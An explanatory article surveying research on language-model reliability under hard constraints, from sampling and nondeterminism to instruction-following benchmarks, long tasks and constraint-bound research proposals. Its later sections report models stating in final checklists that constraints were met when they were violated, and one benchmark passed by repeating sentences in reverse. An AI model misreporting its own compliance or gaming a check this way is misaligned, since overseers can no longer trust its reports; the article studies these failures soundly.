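# Reliability of language models in scientific and engineering tasks with hard constraints

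## How a language model writes and what a hard constraint demands

A large language model is a computer program that continues a text. Its makers train it on a very large amount of writing to compute which continuations of a given text are likely. Scientists and engineers use such models to propose molecules and crystals, plan experiments, draw up schedules, suggest drug doses and write mathematical proofs. Many of these tasks have rules that allow no exceptions. The power stations on an electric grid must together generate as much power as customers use plus what is lost in the lines. An atom can form only a limited number of bonds, and every step of a proof must be valid.

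A program that writes likely text does not necessarily write text that obeys a rule. How often it does depends on the task, the model and any other software used with the model.

### One token at a time

A model reads and writes tokens, units of text that may be a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Its vocabulary is fixed and typically holds tens or hundreds of thousands of them. From the text so far, the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a formula known as softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

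$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, and the temperature $T$ is set outside the model. The decoder, which is separate software, then picks one token and adds it to the text, and the model scores the whole vocabulary again for the next position.

In *The Token Not Taken*, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) work through a toy case in which an assistant that handles refund requests must choose its next step from a vocabulary of four tokens. For simplicity, they treat each step as a single token.

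| Next token | Score | Probability at T = 0.5 | at T = 1 | at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| look up the order | 2.5 | 0.869 | 0.637 | 0.453 |
| escalate the case | 1.35 | 0.087 | 0.202 | 0.255 |
| ask for clarification | 1.0 | 0.043 | 0.142 | 0.214 |
| deny the request | −1.0 | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.079 |

A sampling decoder draws one token at random according to these probabilities. At temperature 1, the assistant would look up the order in about 64 runs out of 100 and deny the request in about two. A lower temperature moves probability towards the highest-scoring token, and a higher one spreads it more evenly. A temperature of zero would mean dividing by zero, so at that setting software usually takes the highest-scoring token every time, which is called greedy decoding.

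The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the tokens before it:

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

A text of three tokens with probabilities 0.6, 0.9 and 0.5 therefore has probability 0.27. This product has no term for rules. A rule affects the output only to the extent that training or the wording of the request has made the tokens that break it improbable, and the chance of producing at least one such token grows with the length of the text. Suppose denying the request is forbidden and a text has fifty positions with exactly the scores in the table. Sampling at temperature 1 would then produce at least one forbidden token in about 62 percent of texts, and sampling at temperature 0.5 would still do so in about 4 percent.

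### Hard and soft constraints

A hard constraint is a pass-or-fail condition, and an output that fails even one is unusable. A soft constraint is a preference that an output can meet to some degree and that a designer can trade against other preferences.

In ordinary organic chemistry, a neutral carbon atom forms four bonds, and a chemist can't make a structure that gives it five. This is a hard constraint. Low synthesis cost is a soft constraint, since a chemist may accept a more expensive route to a better drug. Similarly, a lifting hook must hold its rated load without bending, while low weight is desirable only at a price the customer will pay. Medicine has equally strict rules. Patients with rheumatoid arthritis take methotrexate once a week, on whichever day they prefer, and taking the same dose daily can kill them.

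Some hard constraints are set by people rather than by nature. A funding agency makes its budget limit hard by rejecting any application that exceeds it, whereas the same sum in a household budget might be only a target.

An output is feasible if it satisfies every hard constraint of its task. It is valid if it is well formed under the rules of a notation or of basic chemistry or physics, which is a weaker property. For example, if the task is to name an alcohol with two carbon atoms, dimethyl ether is a valid answer because the molecule exists and each atom has its proper number of bonds, but it is not feasible because it is not an alcohol.

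### Variation, error and the missing guarantee

People who call language models unreliable may mean that the same request produces different outputs on different days, that the output is wrong, or that nothing rules out a wrong output next time, however good the record so far. These complaints often occur together, but their remedies differ. Controlling the random draws reduces variation. Reducing errors requires better scores, through a better model or better information in the request. A guarantee requires something that makes violations impossible or catches every one that occurs.

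Setting the temperature to zero removes variation by making the model always choose the token it scores highest, whether or not that choice is right. In the refund example, this eliminates the two denials in a hundred, which looks like an improvement in safety. But if a regulation forbade the assistant to look up the order, temperature zero would raise the violation rate from 64 percent to 100 percent.

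Outputs that are stable and wrong are easy to find in practice. Riasat (2026), in *When Stability Fails*, gave GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 a table of gene statistics and asked them to select genes by stated criteria, running each prompt ten times. On a ranking task with borderline genes, each model made the same selection in all ten runs. Gemini's selection exactly matched that of a standard statistical program, GPT-5.2's overlapped with it only slightly, and Claude's did not overlap at all. On another prompt, Claude listed twenty gene names per run that were not in the table. The study shows that a model can repeat the same mistake in every run, but it covers only one data set and newer models have since replaced all three, so it is weak evidence of how common the fault is now.

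Disagreement between runs can still be a warning sign of errors. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) reports that, across 8,000 runs of AI agents (models that carry out a task in several steps), accuracy was 82 to 87 percent on tasks where an agent acted in nearly the same way each time, and 41 to 65 percent where its actions varied widely. Consistency was not a reliable sign of accuracy on hard tasks, where automatic scoring marked 52 of 61 consistent cases as incorrect, and about 70 percent of those 52 were true errors.

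A guarantee covers only the property it specifies. Guntupalli (2026), in *Deterministic Execution Frameworks for Hybrid Symbolic–Probabilistic Computational Pipelines*, had a language model analyse contracts while software forced its output into a fixed format. The format was right every time, but at temperature 0.7 the three runs on each of six documents all differed in content. Guntupalli's alternative, a conventional program with 25 written rules, gave identical findings on every repetition, so its mistakes would recur too. On 85 synthetic contracts, it raised 14 false alarms and missed 5 clauses.

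### Why temperature zero may not repeat itself

Without a random draw, the same request should produce the same text, but often it does not because of how computers do arithmetic. They store most numbers with a limited count of digits, in a format called floating point, and the resulting rounding can make a sum depend on the order of addition. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an article from September 2025, illustrates this with a machine that keeps three digits. Adding 23.4 to 1230 gives 1253.4, which the machine stores as 1250, and adding another 23.4 gives 1270 after rounding. If the machine adds the two small numbers first, it gets 46.8, and adding 1230 to that gives 1280 after rounding.

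A model's scores are the result of very long sums of this kind. Providers process many users' requests together in batches to make better use of expensive processors, and the software adds numbers in a different order for different batch sizes. The last digits of a score can therefore depend on how many other users send requests at the same moment. This usually has no visible effect, but when two tokens are almost tied, it can change which one scores higher. The model then generates every later token from a different preceding text.

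Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) recorded such a flip in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*. In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75 percent and "have" 43.91 percent. In another, "have" was ahead, with 46.65 percent to 46.64 percent for "know". They ran four small models with greedy decoding on twelve combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. One reasoning model's accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems varied across the combinations with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points in a common 16-bit number format, but did not vary in a 32-bit format.

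Thinking Machines Lab attributes the changing order of addition mainly to batch size. It disputes the explanation that the scheduling of parallel threads inside the processor is responsible, because a processor that repeats one matrix multiplication a thousand times returns exactly the same bits each time. The measurements by Yuan and colleagues also fit the lab's account, since they compare different batch sizes and machines. To test its explanation directly, the lab sent one request a thousand times at temperature zero to a large open model, Qwen3-235B, and received 80 different texts, all identical for the first 102 tokens. After it rewrote the arithmetic so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, all thousand texts were the same. The rewritten arithmetic was slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, a job that had taken 26 seconds took 42.

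*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) therefore treats exact repetition as a solvable engineering problem, and describes a rival scheme, LLM-42, that does the extra work only for requests that need it. Few users of a commercial service control any of this, and some cannot even choose the temperature. AWS's *Claude Fable 5* page, for example, lists 1.0 as the only temperature a user may set for that model, which Anthropic launched in June 2026. In *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, Cui and Alexander (2026) had six models repeat a data analysis ten times per setting. GPT-5-mini accepted no custom temperature, and GPT-5.2 accepted one only with its reasoning switched off. Even when they could set the temperature to zero, the results sometimes differed, in some cases enough to change the conclusion.

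### Checking an answer and finding one

Five exams, in algebra, biology, chemistry, drama and economics, have to fit into Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday, with one session a day. Seven pairs of exams share students and so cannot fall on the same day: algebra–biology, algebra–chemistry, biology–chemistry, biology–drama, chemistry–drama, chemistry–economics and drama–economics. Someone proposes algebra and drama on Monday, biology and economics on Tuesday, and chemistry on Wednesday. Checking the proposal takes seven comparisons, one for each pair, and shows that it satisfies every constraint.

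Finding a valid timetable takes more work than checking one. There are 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 243 ways to assign the exams, and only 6 of them break no rule. When the timetable is filled in one exam at a time, an early choice can make it impossible to finish well before a conflict appears. If algebra goes on Monday and drama on Tuesday, which no rule forbids, biology and chemistry must both go on Wednesday because each clashes with algebra and drama. But biology and chemistry also clash with each other. The mistake was putting drama on Tuesday, and it shows up only two exams later. With thirty exams and ten sessions, there are 10 to the power of 30 possible assignments, but checking one never takes more than 435 comparisons.

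Checkers and solvers are both deterministic programs. A checker tests whether a given output satisfies the constraints, and a solver searches for an output that does, often the best one. Solvers avoid the dead end above by undoing earlier choices or by ruling out whole groups of assignments at once. A solver that completes its search can also report that no answer exists, as it would here if Wednesday were unavailable.

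A language model that writes from left to right faces the same problem as the person with the half-filled timetable. Pachet and Roy (2026), in *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models*, prove that this problem can be computationally hard. They construct a model that writes a row of zeros and ones at random, each standing for "false" or "true", and then ends the text at once only if the row satisfies a given logical formula. Each step is quick to compute, and so is the probability of any finished text. But finding the most probable text that ends at that point means finding a row that satisfies the formula, a classic problem for which nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. Sampling with exactly the right probabilities under such a rule is also hard, because each step requires the chance that the unfinished text will end as required, summed over an enormous number of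 possible endings. These theorems concern the worst case, so a model may well write a line of exactly twelve syllables when asked. Rules that concern only the opening words are easy to impose.

Checking an answer is not always easier than producing it. Confirming that a timetable is the best possible one may take as much search as finding it, and no program can verify from a new drug's chemical formula alone that it will help patients.

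### Where a rule can be enforced

Developers can train a model to follow a rule, using examples or rewards that make violations less likely, though seldom impossible. They can design the notation so that every string the model could write stands for a valid object. They can also use constrained decoding, which blocks tokens that would break a formal rule before the decoder picks one. After the model has written its output, a checker can test it, and the surrounding software can discard a failed output (filtering), change it into a valid one (repair) or send it back to the model for another attempt. A solver can take over the search, leaving the model to translate a request from ordinary language into the solver's input, though the model may translate it wrongly. A human can give final approval, as a pharmacist does before dispensing a drug, and may notice a broken rule that nobody had written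 down.

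## Satisfying many rules at once

Most scientific and engineering outputs have to satisfy several hard constraints at once. If a model satisfies each of ten constraints 95 percent of the time and the failures are independent, about 60 percent of its outputs satisfy all ten (0.95^10). If it satisfies each constraint 80 percent of the time, 11 percent do.

It therefore matters which rate a study reports. The per-constraint rate is the share of individual constraints satisfied, averaged over all outputs. The all-constraints rate is the share of outputs that satisfy all their constraints, and only those outputs are usable.

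### A test with up to twelve rules

*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) measured both rates with a benchmark called Constraint Saturation Evaluation, which has 36 kinds of rules about the form of a text. One prompt asks for a short essay on renewable energy that avoids the letter "e", has exactly three paragraphs of at least two sentences each, uses no word longer than eight letters, and includes "solar", "carbon" and "wind". These rules have little to do with science, but they are hard constraints, and a checker can determine exactly whether a text meets each one. The software that composed the prompts rejected combinations it could show to be contradictory, such as exactly 50 words in six sentences of at least ten words each.

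The pass rate depends on whether a program or a language model checks the answers. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) describes an earlier experiment by Harada and colleagues with ten instructions at once. A language model judge passed 65.7 percent of the answers, and a program passed 21.3 percent.

Fifteen models answered Vasileva's prompts, which carried from one to twelve rules. Averaged over the models, the per-constraint rate with $k$ rules closely followed

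$$72.0\% \times 0.922^{\,k-1}$$

so each additional rule cut the rate to about 92 percent of its previous value. Vasileva fitted this formula to prompts with one to eight rules, and it then predicted the rates for nine to twelve with an average error of 0.2 percentage points. The all-constraints rate fell much faster. With eight rules, the models satisfied 41 percent of the individual rules but all eight in only 5.7 percent of responses. With twelve, the rates were 29 and 1.4 percent.

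GPT-5.5 did best, with a per-constraint rate of 79.8 percent and an all-constraints rate of 64.2 percent over all prompts. Claude 4.7 Opus came second, with 67.0 and 49.6 percent. GPT-5.5's all-constraints rate fell below half at seven rules, and Claude's at six. The rate fell below half at three rules or fewer for twelve of the fifteen models.

The models usually followed rules that need a single decision, avoiding a forbidden word in 90 percent of cases and digits in 83 percent. They hit an exact word or character count in at most 15 percent of cases. When every word in the text had to be different, they scored 79 percent with partial credit but fully complied only 28 percent of the time. Power balances and budgets are more like word counts than forbidden words, because they are also totals over the whole output, and one late change can make them wrong.

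A text could pass and still be poor. One prompt required seven sentences whose word counts read the same forwards and backwards. Claude 4.7 Opus drafted, counted and revised, but failed because two of the three pairs of sentences that should have matched in length differed by one word. Llama 3.1 405B passed by repeating its first three sentences in reverse order at the end.

### The arithmetic of joint success

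Vasileva measured the correlation between failures on different rules, where 0 means the failures are unrelated and 1 means two rules always fail together. The average across pairs of rules was 0.067. The few high values, around 0.5, came from pairs that depend on the same feature of the text. For example, a response with the wrong number of sentences breaks both a rule that sets that number and a rule that the sentences' first letters spell a given word. Because almost no pair of rules was easier to satisfy together than separately, a user could not avoid the decline by choosing compatible rules.

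Even though the rules are nearly independent, multiplying the average pass rates greatly underestimates how often a response satisfies all eight. If every model had a 41 percent chance of satisfying each rule, all eight would hold in 0.41 to the eighth power of responses, or 0.08 percent. The measured rate is 5.7 percent, about 70 times higher.

Much of the gap comes from differences between models. Taking each model's per-constraint rate at eight rules, raising it to the eighth power, and averaging the fifteen results gives 1.5 percent. GPT-5.5 accounts for most of that average, because its rate of 0.802 gives 17 percent, while Grok 4.1's rate of 0.403 gives 0.07 percent.

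Differences in pass rate between rules can raise or lower the all-constraints rate. They lower it when they occur within one prompt. Two rules with pass rates of 90 and 10 percent are both satisfied 9 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for two rules at 50 percent. They raise the average when easy rules are concentrated in some prompts and hard rules in others. If half the prompts had eight rules at 80 percent and the other half had eight rules at 2 percent, the per-constraint rate would again be 41 percent, but the all-constraints rate would be 8.4 percent. Purely random selection would not group rules like this, but Vasileva's filter, which rejected about 82 percent of combinations of eight, may have done so to some extent.

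A model can also fail most of the rules at once by refusing the request or running out of tokens before it answers, and its other responses then satisfy more rules than its average. Gemini 3.1 Pro satisfied 42.1 percent of individual rules and every rule in 39.4 percent of responses, so it usually got either everything right or very little. Vasileva's correlations are medians across the models, so a minority of models with this pattern would barely change them. The finding of near-independence probably holds for most of the fifteen models but not all.

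A second benchmark, *ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), shows a similar decline. It spreads one to three program-checked rules over conversations of four to ten user turns, and includes only tasks that a strong model solved at least once in eight attempts. The best of 14 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, satisfied every rule in 48.4 percent of tasks, and the average was 25.1 percent. For most models, the success rate with three rules was about a third of the rate with one. A model that succeeded 41 percent of the time with one rule would thus succeed about 14 percent of the time with three, compared with 7 percent if its chances of meeting each rule were independent. Conversation length made no detectable difference, which suggests that the models had trouble meeting the rules together, not remembering them.

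### Settings that lowered some scores

Vasileva limited most models to 4,096 tokens per response. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate work before their answer, can reach that limit before they finish. Claude 4.7 Opus ranked tenth under this limit and second with 16,384 tokens, the limit used for its published score. A higher limit also helped DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose rate of satisfying all constraints then fell below half at five rules instead of three.

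The models also had to mark where their final answer began and ended. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in only 47 percent of responses, and when the marks were missing, the checkers scored everything it had written, including any notes and drafts. Omitting the marks is a failure to follow an instruction, but it is weak evidence of whether the model followed the other rules.

The benchmark counts a refusal as a failure, which lowered the scores of OpenAI's models in particular. Refusals made up about half of GPT-5.2's and GPT-5.4 Pro's failures on satisfiable prompts, 17 percent of GPT-5.5's and under 1 percent of the Llama models'. An engineer would much prefer a refusal to an output that breaks a rule without warning. Vasileva left out 397 of Claude 4.7 Opus's 4,527 prompts, most of them because Anthropic's safety filter had blocked them.

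The checkers also had faults. An audit of an earlier version with 30 rules cast doubt on about a tenth of the recorded failures. Vasileva corrected the main faults before computing the final results but left one in an ordering task, where roughly 27 percent of the sampled failures were correct answers that the program could not read.

Vasileva deliberately did not prompt the models to plan or reason first, and reasoning can make a large difference. When Xu and colleagues turned on reasoning in Qwen3.5 27B, an open model, the rate at which it met all constraints rose from 22.3 to 37.6 percent. Vasileva's figures therefore understate what several of the models could do, and the ranking of the models is less reliable than the general pattern.

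### Planning, correction and retries

Vasileva tested three remedies, each on three models. Asking for a plan before the answer did not consistently help, and GPT-5.5 managed one rule fewer with a plan than without. Having each model check and revise its own response raised the all-constraints rate by 11.5 percentage points for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 3.7 for GPT-5.5, but did not raise it for Claude 4.7 Opus.

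Making five separate attempts and counting a success if any of them passed helped more. If each attempt at a prompt independently had a 20 percent chance of passing, at least one of five would pass with probability $1-0.8^5$, or 67 percent. Assuming independence, Vasileva expected peak gains of 51 to 54 percentage points for the three models but observed 22 to 24. The five texts nearly always differed, but the failures recurred. With five attempts, Claude 4.6 Opus's success rate fell below half at five rules instead of three. To get this gain, a user also needs a checker to identify which of the five attempts to keep.

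A model can satisfy more rules at once if it satisfies each one more reliably. For twelve independent rules to all hold in 90 percent of responses, a model must satisfy each one 99.1 percent of the time.

Following every rule gets harder as the list grows. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) gave five models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, between 10 and 160 simple rules, such as required words and paragraph counts. At 80 rules, none of the 160 responses from any model followed them all. The models may still have followed most of the rules, since a model with a 94 percent chance of following each of 80 independent rules would follow all of them in only about one response in 160.

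Vasileva compares the limit of five or six rules to the limit of human working memory, but the number depends heavily on the kind of rule. Kutomanov gave GPT-4o mini, a much older model, lists of rules that each replaced one word with another in a meaningless text. The model could follow about 37 of these rules at once while making 95 percent of the replacements correctly.

### Long tasks

Success also multiplies along a sequence of steps. If each step succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, and no later step can undo an error, then $n$ steps succeed with probability $p^n$. The number of steps at which the chance of success has fallen to $s$ is

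$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 69 | 1 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 10 |
| 0.9999 | 6,931 | 100 |

Cutting the error rate per step to a tenth lets a model complete tasks ten times as long. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this formula to argue that small gains on short tests can bring large gains on long tasks. They then test whether accuracy per step stays constant.

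The task needs no planning and no outside knowledge. The model receives a list that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of a set of common words. Each turn, it gets one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first step, but even for the best of this group, Qwen3-32B, the chance of having made no errors fell below 50 percent within 15 turns. With a constant accuracy of 99 percent per turn, that would have taken 69 turns.

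Accuracy per turn fell as the task went on, either because the text was getting longer or because it now contained mistakes. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of earlier turns to include wrong answers at a chosen rate. With a fully correct record, very large models were nearly perfect, but smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone reduced their accuracy. Models of every size became less accurate as the share of inserted errors rose. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning, and suggest that a model trained to produce likely continuations will tend to continue a text full of errors with more errors.

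Reasoning removed the effect in the models tested. With reasoning on, Qwen3 models were as accurate at turn 100 after a record of only wrong answers as after a correct record. Removing old turns from the record helped models without reasoning. Asking models to recheck their earlier totals gave mixed results, because the rechecking used up space and introduced new errors.

Reasoning also let models complete longer tasks in a single response. DeepSeek-V3, answering directly, could reliably add only about six numbers, while its reasoning counterpart R1 could add over 100. The longest tasks that models completed at 80 percent success were 120 steps for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 2,176 for GPT-5. If GPT-5's errors were independent and equally likely at every step, it made about one error per 10,000 steps, on a task that a short conventional program would do without error.

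### Newer models

All the models in these tests of addition date from 2025 or earlier, and task lengths have grown quickly since. The evaluation organisation METR tracks AI time horizons, which *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) defines as the time people need for software tasks that an AI solves with 50 percent probability. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that this length had been doubling every four months, and that exponential growth continued in METR's November update for some abilities, with weaker results on tasks that require judgment. In the simple formula, each doubling amounts to halving the error rate per step, though human time is only a rough measure of steps. Fithian found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes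 to 5 hours. A 50 percent success rate is also a low standard for a hard constraint, and by the same formula, the length at 99 percent success is 69 times shorter.

The number of operations in a task can also be misleading, because a model can put many of them into one script. Huang, Hua and colleagues (2026) re-examined existing command-line tasks in *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* Of the automatically generated tasks that models could solve, 94 percent needed no more than three rounds of commands. Huang and colleagues then built 105 tasks from successive segments. Each segment starts from the state the previous one left and contains an obstacle that appears only when the commands run. None of six models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, passed half of these tasks. To finish a six-segment task half the time, a model must pass each segment about 89 percent of the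 time.

Other tests from October 2026 had similar results. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) reports that many models made substantial progress on long command-line tasks without completing them. In *ExeWorldBench* (2026), models write code for three-dimensional scenes in which one mechanical event sets off the next. On one group of tasks, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 (working through the coding tool Claude Code) scored about a fifth as high on 13-step sequences as on short ones. GPT-6 Astra's score fell much less when it worked through OpenAI's coding tool, Codex CLI, which suggests that the software around a model can matter as much as the model itself.

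### Whether probabilistic generation is the fault

Some critics conclude that a program that writes by probability is unsuited to exact work. Sinha and colleagues note that their formula shares its assumptions with 2023 slides by the computer scientist Yann LeCun, one of which is titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". "Autoregressive" means writing token by token. If every token has a fixed chance of leading away from all correct answers, and the model cannot return to one, the chance of a correct text shrinks towards zero as the text grows.

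Energy-based models are a proposed alternative. They assign a number, called an energy, to each complete candidate output, and a search then looks for the candidate with the lowest energy. In TWiT.tv's *Why Energy-Based AI Models Could Change How Businesses Use Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Patrick Hillmann of Logical Intelligence, which sells an energy-based system called Kona, argues that critical systems need repeatable results and that this method provides them. He would use energy-based models for critical decisions and keep language models for conversation. The article is an AI-written summary of an interview and contains no test results for Kona, so it is little more than evidence of the company's position.

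The argument from multiplying errors is weaker than it looks because better models have greatly reduced the chance of an error, and a reasoning model can notice a wrong total and correct it before answering. Self-conditioning does support the argument, but it disappeared in the reasoning models that Sinha and colleagues tested.

The all-constraints rate also collapsed when Vasileva ran the benchmark with greedy decoding, which involves no random draws, so random choice is not the main problem either. A deterministic energy-based model can also repeat the same mistake every time. It learns its energies from examples, and if those energies are wrong, the output with the lowest energy may break a rule. Its designers can prevent this by writing the rule into the search as a fixed condition, but developers can also attach a checker or a solver to a language model.

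Mathematically, the two approaches are close relatives. Taking the negative logarithm of a text's probability,

$$E(x) = -\ln P(x)$$

turns any language model into an energy-based model of whole texts, in which the most probable text has the lowest energy. What remains of the contrast is that an energy-based system judges complete outputs, whereas a language model commits itself from left to right. This is a real advantage on problems with dead ends, like the exam timetable, although finding the lowest energy can itself be a very hard search.

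The critics are right that errors compound across rules and steps, even if not at a constant rate. They are also right that language models don't guarantee zero violations, with or without random sampling. At a rate of one violation per 10,000 steps, an output of 1,000 steps has an almost 10% chance of containing at least one violation.

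## Research proposals and tool calls that break stated limits

A model may break a rule because it has lost track of it, or despite being able to repeat it word for word. To tell these cases apart, Kruthof (2026, *Models Recall What They Violate*) had models develop research proposals over several turns and separately asked them to recite their limits.

### Thirty-eight research briefs

Each of Kruthof's 38 briefs contains a research question from one of 24 fields, such as ecology or materials science. It also lists five to eight hard constraints and three to five "banned moves", which are additions the proposal must not make. Kruthof worded the 234 hard constraints so that a reader could check each one with a yes or no.

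Seven models (GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.3 70B) worked on every brief under four conditions. In the first, the model wrote its proposal in a single reply. In the other three, it gave a first idea, revised it over four turns and then wrote the final version. In the neutral condition, the user wrote only "Continue." between the first and last turns. In the pressure condition, the user asked for more novelty, a clearer mechanism, an extra component and a tighter causal explanation. The fourth condition added two pauses to the pressure condition, during which the model went back over the brief. The standing instructions always told the model to refuse any refinement that would violate a hard constraint.

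After each of the first five turns, the software copied the conversation and asked the model, in the copy, to repeat the objective, constraints and banned moves verbatim. The original conversation continued without this exchange, so the question could not serve as a reminder. Kruthof counted a model as knowing the rules if it reproduced at least 80 percent of the items after the fifth turn. Average recall was 97.3 percent. The shortfall came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose answers hit a length limit. It recalled everything once Kruthof raised the limit.

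A language model then scored each final proposal from 0 to 4. A score of 4 meant the proposal fully met every hard constraint, 3 meant it stretched one or handled it ambiguously, and 2 meant it clearly violated one.

### From 10,000 residents to 1,000

The research question in one brief is whether vaccine hesitancy in US counties, measured before the season, predicts the weekly peak of measles outbreaks. The brief's sixth hard constraint excludes counties with fewer than 10,000 residents.

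Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was given a limit of at least 10,000 residents per county, but its first reply proposed to include counties with at least 1,000. The checklist at the end of that reply also gave the limit as 1,000 and marked it as satisfied. Over the next four turns, the model added a permutation test and other statistical methods, and the wrong number stayed in every checklist. The final proposal also contained it, again marked as satisfied. Yet when the software prompted the model to list the constraints after turn 5, it reproduced all six correctly, including the limit of 10,000.

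The model made the mistake before the user applied any pressure, so pressure cannot have caused it. Its recall was also less consistent than the last test suggests, because it gave the limit as 1,000 after turns 2 and 4 and as 10,000 after turns 1, 3 and 5. It may have been copying its earlier checklists. Sinha and colleagues found a similar effect, in which the models they tested made more mistakes when the record already contained some.

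### Violations by condition and type

Pressure made violations more common across the whole set. Kruthof also had people rate 109 of the proposals, with three raters for each.

| Condition | Judged less than fully compliant by a model | Containing a clear violation according to people |
|---|---|---|
| Single reply | 33.2% | 7.7% (2 of 26) |
| Neutral turns | 31.3% | 21.4% (3 of 14) |
| Pressure | 53.2% | 36.6% (15 of 41) |
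| Pressure with pauses | 46.6% | 35.7% (10 of 28) |

The model's column is higher partly because it includes stretched constraints. Forgetting probably doesn't explain the increase, since the longest conversation filled only 6.3 percent of the model's context window. A model may instead prioritize the latest request over the brief, but that can't be the whole explanation, because models given identical requests behaved very differently.

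With Claude Opus 4.6 judging every model, the share of runs under pressure in which a model recalled the limits well but did not fully comply with them ranged from 7.9 percent for GPT-5.4 to 93.4 percent for Llama 3.3 70B. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, the range was 42.1 to 98.7 percent, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest share. The shares and the ranking therefore depend on the judge, but the average drop in score under pressure was about a third of a point with either judge.

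"Violate" is too strong for many of these cases. The Opus judge gave 91 percent of them a score of 3, which means the constraint was stretched. The human raters were harsher, and of the 106 constraints they found unsatisfied, they called 59 clear violations.

The next table gives the share of constraints that a model judge marked as stretched or violated in proposals from the five commercial models.

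| Type of constraint | Number | All conditions | Under pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resource limit | 7 | 19.8% | 25.7% |
| Count or scope limit | 7 | 9.6% | 15.7% |
| Data source | 16 | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| Minimum sample | 35 | 5.3% | 6.0% |
| Design requirement | 71 | 4.4% | 5.8% |
| Method requirement | 56 | 3.8% | 4.5% |
| Duration | 17 | 2.8% | 3.0% |
| Prohibition | 25 | 2.5% | 3.6% |

The order of the rows is tentative because a language model assigned the constraint types and the two worst rows are based on seven constraints each. Vasileva found a similar pattern with prompts whose rules contradicted each other. When a prohibition conflicted with a requirement, all fifteen models tended to follow the prohibition and drop the requirement. Resource limits may have the worst results because, like word counts, they usually apply to a total, and each added component can push that total over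 the limit.

### Programs, people and a model as judge

A deterministic checker could test 104 of the 234 constraints, because they contain a number such as a budget or a maximum duration. In 2,981 comparisons, the checkers agreed with the model judge 96.3 percent of the time. That is less impressive than it sounds, because both passed nearly everything. The checkers flagged 0.5 percent of the cases and the judge 3.9 percent, and two raters flagging at those rates at random would agree about 95.6 percent of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

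$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Kruthof obtained 0.16. Some of the disagreement is because a program that compares numbers has no category for "stretched". When only clear violations counted, kappa rose to 0.37.

The model judge probably missed violations. Human raters found 12.6 percent of 486 constraints unsatisfied, while the judge found 5.3 percent of the same constraints unsatisfied. The judge had read the models' closing checklists, which Kruthof removed from the human raters' copies, and the claims of compliance in them may have influenced its ratings. The human ratings are an imperfect standard too, since pairs of raters averaged a kappa of 0.46 on the constraints that checkers could test.

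The models' final checklists did not help find violations. Of the 282 constraints that the judge considered stretched or violated, 229 appeared in these checklists. The models marked 223 of them as met and flagged none. Some of the judge's verdicts are doubtful, however. Another model reread 50 of the cases. It confirmed only 6, rejected 19 and could not decide on 25, often because the proposal had no breakdown to support its claim of meeting the budget.

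Reminders had mixed effects. With the pauses, Qwen3-235B recalled the constraints well but failed to fully comply with them 36 percent of the time, down from 55 percent. Llama's rate barely changed. Kruthof also had a second model name the broken constraints after each turn. Of the four models tested this way, only Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite clearly improved.

### Limits on tool calls

Whether a proposal stretches a constraint is partly a matter of opinion, but a program can count tool calls exactly. A tool is a program that a model can use by writing a request in a set format, such as a database search. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CCTU*, tested nine models on 200 question-answering tasks that limit how the model may use its tools. The constraints fall into twelve categories:

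- **Resources:** the number of rounds, of tool calls in total, and of calls to a particular tool.
- **Behaviour:** which tool must come before another, which must run together, and how many may run at once.
- **Toolset:** using only tools and settings that exist, supplying every required setting, and giving each value in the right type.
- **Response:** the length, format and required content of the final answer.

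In one task, the model must identify a monument from a chain of clues and determine whether it is older than the telephone. The model has at most 20 rounds. It may call the tool that identifies philosophers only once, and must do so before looking up any historical figure. Its answer must end with a full stop.

A checker examined every step and explained any violation to the model, which could then try again. Qwen3-32B drafted the constraints, and reviewers corrected 44 of the 200 tasks. One draft allowed only one tool call for a question that needed two.

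Every model violated at least one constraint in more than half of the tasks, and DeepSeek-V3.2 did so in 86.8 percent. The tasks have seven categories of constraint on average, so a model that satisfied each category 91 percent of the time, independently of the others, would still violate at least one in about half of the tasks.

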